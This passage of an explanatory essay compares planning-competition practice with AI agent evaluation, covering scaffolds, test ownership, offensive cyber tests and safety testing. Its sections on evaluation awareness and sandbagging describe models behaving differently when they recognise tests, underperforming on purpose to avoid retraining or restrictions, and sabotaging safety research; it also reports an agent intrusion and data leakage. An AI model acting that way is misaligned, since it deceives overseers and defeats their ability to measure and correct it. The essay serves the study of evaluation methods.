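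Michael Katz and Silvan Sievers, also writing for the 2019 workshop, observed that organisers often choose domains to encourage work on a particular difficulty. The winners may do worse on other domains, yet researchers often treat them as the state of the art. Katz and Sievers proposed keeping the ranking on new domains and adding a second evaluation on as many old ones as possible. In 2023, Fišer and Pommerening asked their audience not to conclude that "winners are the state of the art, others are not". They also asked researchers not to assume that every new paper must compare its planner with that year's winners.

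Both views can be right. The competition gave researchers the shared planners and problems that careful experiments need, but organizers can rank planners without anyone running those experiments. It is hard to say how much of the progress the competitions caused, because nobody can rerun the history of planning without them. Their effect on openness is easier to trace, because since 2008 the rules have required entrants to disclose their code.

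Katz and colleagues say that researchers who use language models for planning are now repeating mistakes that the planning field had learned to avoid. One is to introduce a new method and a new dataset in the same paper, which makes it easy to choose problems that suit the method. Another is to leave out details needed to repeat the work, such as the number of calls to the language model. Even naming the planner may not be enough, since Fast Downward, for example, can run as an optimal, satisficing or agile planner depending on its settings.

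### Is it the model or the scaffold?

The dispute over portfolios has a close parallel in agents, where a good score can come from the model, the scaffold or how the two fit together. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* by testing nine models on nine benchmarks, with more than one scaffold on several of the benchmarks. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. In earlier work, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models with the same scaffold.

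Scaffolds written for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. They won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

The best scaffold also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. In such cases, a ranking of the models depends on the scaffold, as in this invented example:

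| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Model B | 48% | 42% | 45% |

B wins if everyone must use scaffold 1, and A wins if everyone must use scaffold 2. If each developer may choose a scaffold, A wins by 50% to 48%. The last comparison is the relevant one for someone who wants to use the best available system. A researcher who wants to know what changed when one model replaced another needs to keep the scaffold the same.

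A weak scaffold can make a model look much less capable than it is. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had done much better with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than with the leaderboard's own scaffold. Kapoor's team checked the result, which Nicholas Carlini had sent in, and also corrected some grading errors, so the new scaffold accounts for only part of the improvement.

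The choice of model also changed scores on CORE-Bench Hard by up to 36 points when the basic scaffold, Claude Code, stayed the same. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists 77.8% for Opus 4.5, 62.2% for Sonnet 4.5, 46.7% for Sonnet 4 and 42.2% for Opus 4.1.

A specialised scaffold doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with METR's default scaffolds, including ReAct, which lets the model act, see the result and act again. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 produced a longer time horizon than the defaults. Claude Code had helped Opus 4.5 greatly on CORE-Bench, so the benefit of a scaffold depends on the tasks and on the scaffold it replaces.

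Recent results still show large differences when the same model runs in different products. On MBABench 2.0, which has 101 tasks about building financial spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. That is about 16 tasks against eight, so chance could account for some of the gap. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code also scores 7.9%, so a reader who saw only Astra's ChatGPT result would think the two models were tied, while one who saw only its Codex result would think Astra scored twice as high.

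### Old models as baselines

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with LAMA, the reference planner. Researchers will still be able to run LAMA in ten years, but perhaps not all three models. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can rerun it with a fairer scaffold or a larger budget to find out whether its rank would change.

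A model can also change while its name stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice. Companies that resell access to models may also serve versions with differently compressed weights under one name. OpenAI also removed an option from the interface to two of its models, which broke several scaffolds. A tester who repeats last year's evaluation and gets a lower score may therefore have measured a different model or a broken scaffold.

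Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of their runs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens. Other researchers can use them to correct a grading error or look for cheating, but not to see how the same agents would handle new tasks. For that, a tester can store a model with downloadable weights and its scaffold, and run them in every edition of the test, as planning organisers do with LAMA. The model has to be capable enough to solve some of the new tasks, because a score of zero shows only that the test is hard.

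### Who runs the test?

IPC organisers run every entrant's code themselves, on the same machines and under the same limits. A company that reports its own model's score usually chooses the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts, and decides whether to publish the result. It may also know best how to get good results from its model. Even if its score is accurate, it may not be comparable with a rival's score from a different set-up.

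Having volunteer organisers doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because planning is a small field. Two of the seven domains in 2023 came partly from people who had also entered planners. Daniel Gnad and Álvaro Torralba, who submitted Recharging Robots, were on the team behind DecStar, the agile winner, which would have won without that domain too. Clemens Büchner and Patrick Ferber helped to submit Rubik's Cube and also worked on Fast Downward Stone Soup, which would have dropped from second to sixth without that domain. This is not evidence of unfairness, since Rubik's Cube helped DecStar and LAMA even more. Readers can check this only because the organisers published who submitted each domain and every planner's score in it.

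Independent testers have to pay for each run of a commercial model. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected those runs to cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other runs combined. Organisers of planning competitions need computers and time, but they don't pay entrants for each run. If independent testers can't afford the most expensive models, readers may have only the companies' own results for them.

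Published logs also help outsiders find mistakes that scores don't show. One scaffold in the official code for τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, included examples from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only when they analysed the logs of runs they had already paid for, and they discarded the results.

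## Where does the comparison between planners and AI agents fail?

A classical planner receives a complete description of its world and behaves the same way in a competition as anywhere else. Its developers want a high score, and a failed plan harms nobody. An AI agent can differ on all of these points, so some of the competitions' lessons apply only partly to agents.

### Agents have to discover their world

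A planner solving a Gripper problem is given a list of all the rooms, so it never has to look for more. An agent that attacks a computer network may start with little more than a goal, and then has to find out which machines exist, what runs on them and what vulnerabilities they have.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier test networks, the designers had planted a weak route for the models to find, but Zero Energy has none. These are the results, with median times and costs from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

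| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its test networks before.

Planted flaws can make a test much easier. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw. On a real flaw in a large software library, all nine frontier models scored zero. The real flaw may have been harder for other reasons, but a tester who used only the planted one would have learned little about the models' ability to find real flaws.

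A tester who doesn't plant a route can't be sure one exists. If every model had failed on Zero Energy, nobody would have known whether the network was secure or the models were weak. Organisers of planning competitions can usually avoid this problem because a generator or a domain-specific program supplies a plan for each instance. In Zero Energy, the Astra models' successes proved that a route existed, which made GPT-5.6 Sol's failure more informative.

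A program can still check whether an agent reached its goal, much as a validator does, even if the agent took an unexpected route. But a failure is harder to explain, because the agent may have missed a machine, or found it and planned badly. A tester can distinguish these by repeating the test and giving the agent an accurate map of the network. If the agent then succeeds, its main difficulty was probably finding machines.

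This difference is partly a matter of degree, because conformant planners work without knowing their exact starting state and FF-Replan worked with a deliberately false model. But the input to these planners still listed every fact and action that could matter, and nobody can write such a list for a real company's network.

### Agents can recognise a test

A planner's developer could add code that recognises Blocksworld and switches to a special method. Organisers can look for such code, but they can't inspect a language model's weights as directly. A language model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the Olmo models already had this ability before fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

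Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of tests. It misbehaves at rate *a* when it believes it is in a test and at rate *b* when it believes the situation is real. The tester then measures

m = r·a + (1 − r)·b.

If a model recognises 80% of test runs as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. For such a model, only the unrecognised runs are evidence of how it behaves in tasks it takes to be real. If 300 runs show no misbehaviour, only about 60 of them count, and they rule out rates above about 5%, whereas all 300 would have ruled out rates above about 1%. But if the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it recognises a test, recognition doesn't distort the result, however common it is.

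*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about where each record came from. Each model's score (AUROC) is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

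Part of this may reflect writing style. In a separate comparison, 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations depended on which model wrote the replies. All the judges rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The format of benchmark questions can also reveal a test, so *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varies benchmark-style wording separately from other signs of testing. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores don't show how often a model would consider the question unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

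A more realistic environment helps disguise a test only if the task is plausible too. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated coding sessions based on their institute's use of Claude Code. On ordinary tasks, even the best model picked out the simulated session only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But all the models they compared did better at this when the task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that whether models recognized a test depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was.

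Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. An automatic grader flagged some runs, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. When reasoning before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test, compared with 17.1% for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus preview may still have recognised as many tests as Sonnet, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

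### Does recognition change what a model does?

The evidence is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models took more harmful covert actions when researchers removed thoughts about testing from their reasoning, and fewer when researchers added them. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the AI Security Institute, which found that such thoughts make open-weight models look safer than they are.

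Other experiments found little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who also added and removed such thoughts but saw at most small changes in the answers of open-weight models. This may be because a model has often settled on its answer before it mentions the test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of the compliance gap, which is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and when it thinks it is not. Only five of the 25 models studied had a gap above 1%.

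The direction of the effect can also vary. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if nothing real seems to be at stake. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often with requests it described as tests of its abilities than with requests it described as tests of its limits. That gap alone doesn't show that the description affected compliance, because the model might be more likely both to comply with milder requests and to describe them as tests of its abilities.

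Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers. The bias fell greatly when the prompt began with a note that it was part of an evaluation. The paper argues that the models had not already been acting on an unspoken belief that they were being tested, because then the note would have changed nothing. But the note may also have worked as a hint to be careful, so the result doesn't show what a model does when it recognises a test on its own.

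Suppressing a model's mentions of testing doesn't always stop it from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of note to their code more often in tests than in real use. When the researchers suppressed every detectable mention of testing in one model's reasoning, it still added the note more often in tests, by 7 percentage points. In a smaller model, the difference was 65 points. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

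Hidden domains stop developers from preparing for particular problems, but a model can still recognise a new task as a test. Unlike evaluations of planners, evaluations of agents therefore also have to hide that they are tests. Testers can draw tasks from real use where possible, and report how easily models can recognise the rest as tests.

### Some participants may want a low score

In most planning competition tracks, a team gains nothing by solving fewer instances. An AI company, however, may benefit from a low score on a test of a dangerous capability, because a high score can oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. A model might also score low on purpose to avoid retraining or restrictions. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

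Planning competitions have faced a mild form of this problem. The 2014 learning track awarded a prize for improvement through learning, which gave teams a reason to submit a planner that performed poorly without it. The 2023 organisers could drop the comparison between performance with and without learning, but safety testers can't simply stop measuring dangerous capabilities.

Companies don't always want low scores either. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity benchmark. Such a score can attract customers as well as restrictions.

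Several experiments show that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when asked to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises one in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a multiple-choice exam and then told them to aim for particular scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also more prone to sandbagging. This is a useful warning about what a developer could make a model do, but obeying such an instruction doesn't show that a model wants to deceive.

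*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gave models cues about the consequences of an evaluation instead of training them to deceive. The effect depended on the task. On programming tasks, the models' reasoning included an intention to underperform, yet they still wrote correct code. Such an intention therefore does not prove that a score understates a model's ability.

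Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to detect feigned memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who doesn't know the answers should get about 25 right. A score of 10 or less would happen by chance only about once in 7,000 tests, so it suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models told to underperform, but the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E or F 58% of the time. If the right answers are spread evenly over the positions, such a model scores near chance, as would a model that doesn't know the answers.

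*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set up a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions while others were decoys. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks. This is a fairer test of detection than a comparison with models known to cheat, because the detecting team didn't know the answers and faced an opponent. But it provides little evidence of how often models sandbag without anyone training or telling them to.

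Running entrants' programs on the organisers' machines, as the competitions do, still helps because it stops a company from choosing which runs to report. But it doesn't guarantee that a program performs as well as it can, so a low score on a dangerous capability needs support from other evidence, such as results on related tasks where the model has no apparent reason to underperform.

### An agent's failure can do harm

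Only the validator carries out what a planner produces, so even a plan that would crash two aircraft in the Airport domain is harmless. An agent's actions, however, take effect during the evaluation, and a fault in the test environment can let them reach other people's systems.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face as an intrusion into a working network, in which a model used vulnerabilities it had found on its own. Giving that run a score of zero would not have undone the intrusion.

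Containers and replays remain useful because they keep the test separate from everything else. But with agents, the tester also has to check that separation before the first run and be able to stop a run that goes wrong. Isolation also makes a test less realistic. The institute kept internet access off in Zero Energy, so the models couldn't look up documentation or download tools as a real attacker could. An isolated test may therefore underestimate what an agent could do outside it.

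### Why safety tests often need an upper bound

Ragnarok solved 77 instances in 2023, which is a lower bound on what it can do. It might have solved 80 with other settings, but the organisers didn't need to know that to name a winner.

By contrast, someone deciding whether to release a model without extra safeguards needs evidence that nobody could get a dangerous level of performance from it, even with a better scaffold and more time. Testing the model with a poor scaffold makes it look safer than it is, which biases the decision towards release.

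A test can never try every scaffold and prompt, so in practice an upper bound on a model's ability is a judgement. That judgement is more convincing if the model falls well short even with generous budgets, good tools and expert help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's caveat that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped.

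A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in response to early results that it could not rule out this level. OpenAI was reasoning from an upper bound, treating the lack of proof that a model is below the threshold as a reason to act.

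Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how uncertain such bounds are. It found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but in Zero Energy the same model compromised a hardened network in every completed run. The targets and starting conditions differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But anyone who had read the first result as a general limit on GPT-6 Astra would have underestimated the model.

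### What Zero Energy's conditions leave open

Thesis9 describes several conditions that affect what one can conclude from the results:

| Condition | Likely effect on the models' success | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Easier | Whether members of the public could get the same help |
| No security team was watching | Easier | Whether the models could avoid detection |
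| A setup error gave extra access to internal systems | Easier | Whether they could break in from outside |
| No internet access | Probably harder | What they could do with outside tools |
| A small network with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear | How they would do in a larger company |

OpenAI reports that Astra, with safeguards on, refused 91.5% of requests in tests with jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't infer from this average refusal rate how often a whole attack would succeed. An attack needs many answers, but one reliable jailbreak might provide all of them.

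The lack of defenders may matter even more. On Irregular's tasks on evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Zero Energy separated these two models completely, but a network with an alert security team might separate them less clearly.

The models had no login credentials, but the setup error let them begin as if an attacker already had a foothold. This makes the Astra models' successes less impressive, since they did not have to break in first. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with this head start, so its failure is stronger evidence of a limit. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

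The institute thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating and calls them "a floor, not a ceiling". They are strong evidence that both Astra models can move through a hardened but unwatched network and find weaknesses that nobody planted, but weaker evidence about a complete attack because of the foothold. Repeating the runs adds little evidence about a complete attack, since 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above about 78% (at 95% confidence) only for this network under these conditions.

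### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

The institute told the models to attack Zero Energy, so their success doesn't show that they would attack a network unasked. Souly and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage research unasked by giving them opportunities to do it, but a model that commits no sabotage in such a test may still be able to.

A weak agent's lack of skill is easy to mistake for good judgement. For example, an agent that can't find the send button will never send a message to the wrong person. To separate skill from judgement, *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines risky moments in phone tasks and measures how often agents choose safely, counting only the moments when they did something relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks and chose safely in 88.0% of the risky moments counted. MobileAgent 3.5 completed 52.8% of ordinary tasks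 but chose safely in only 31.4% of the risky moments counted.

Across all eight models, ordinary skill correlated strongly with doing something relevant at all (0.91) but only weakly with making safe choices (0.24). Eight models are too few to establish that skill and safe choices are unrelated, since the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.81. But the contrast between Opus and MobileAgent is enough to show that a capability score can't replace a test of conduct.

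An agent's tendencies also depend on the set-up. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. A refusal by one version is therefore weak evidence of how another will behave, even if they share most of their training.

A ranking doesn't fully answer either question. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above GPT-6 Astra because it was faster and cheaper, but both broke in every time, so both need safeguards. A ranking by conduct has the same limitation. An agent that leaks confidential data in 2% of tasks ranks above one that does so in 4%, but if it handles 1,000 tasks a day, it still leaks data in about 20 of them.
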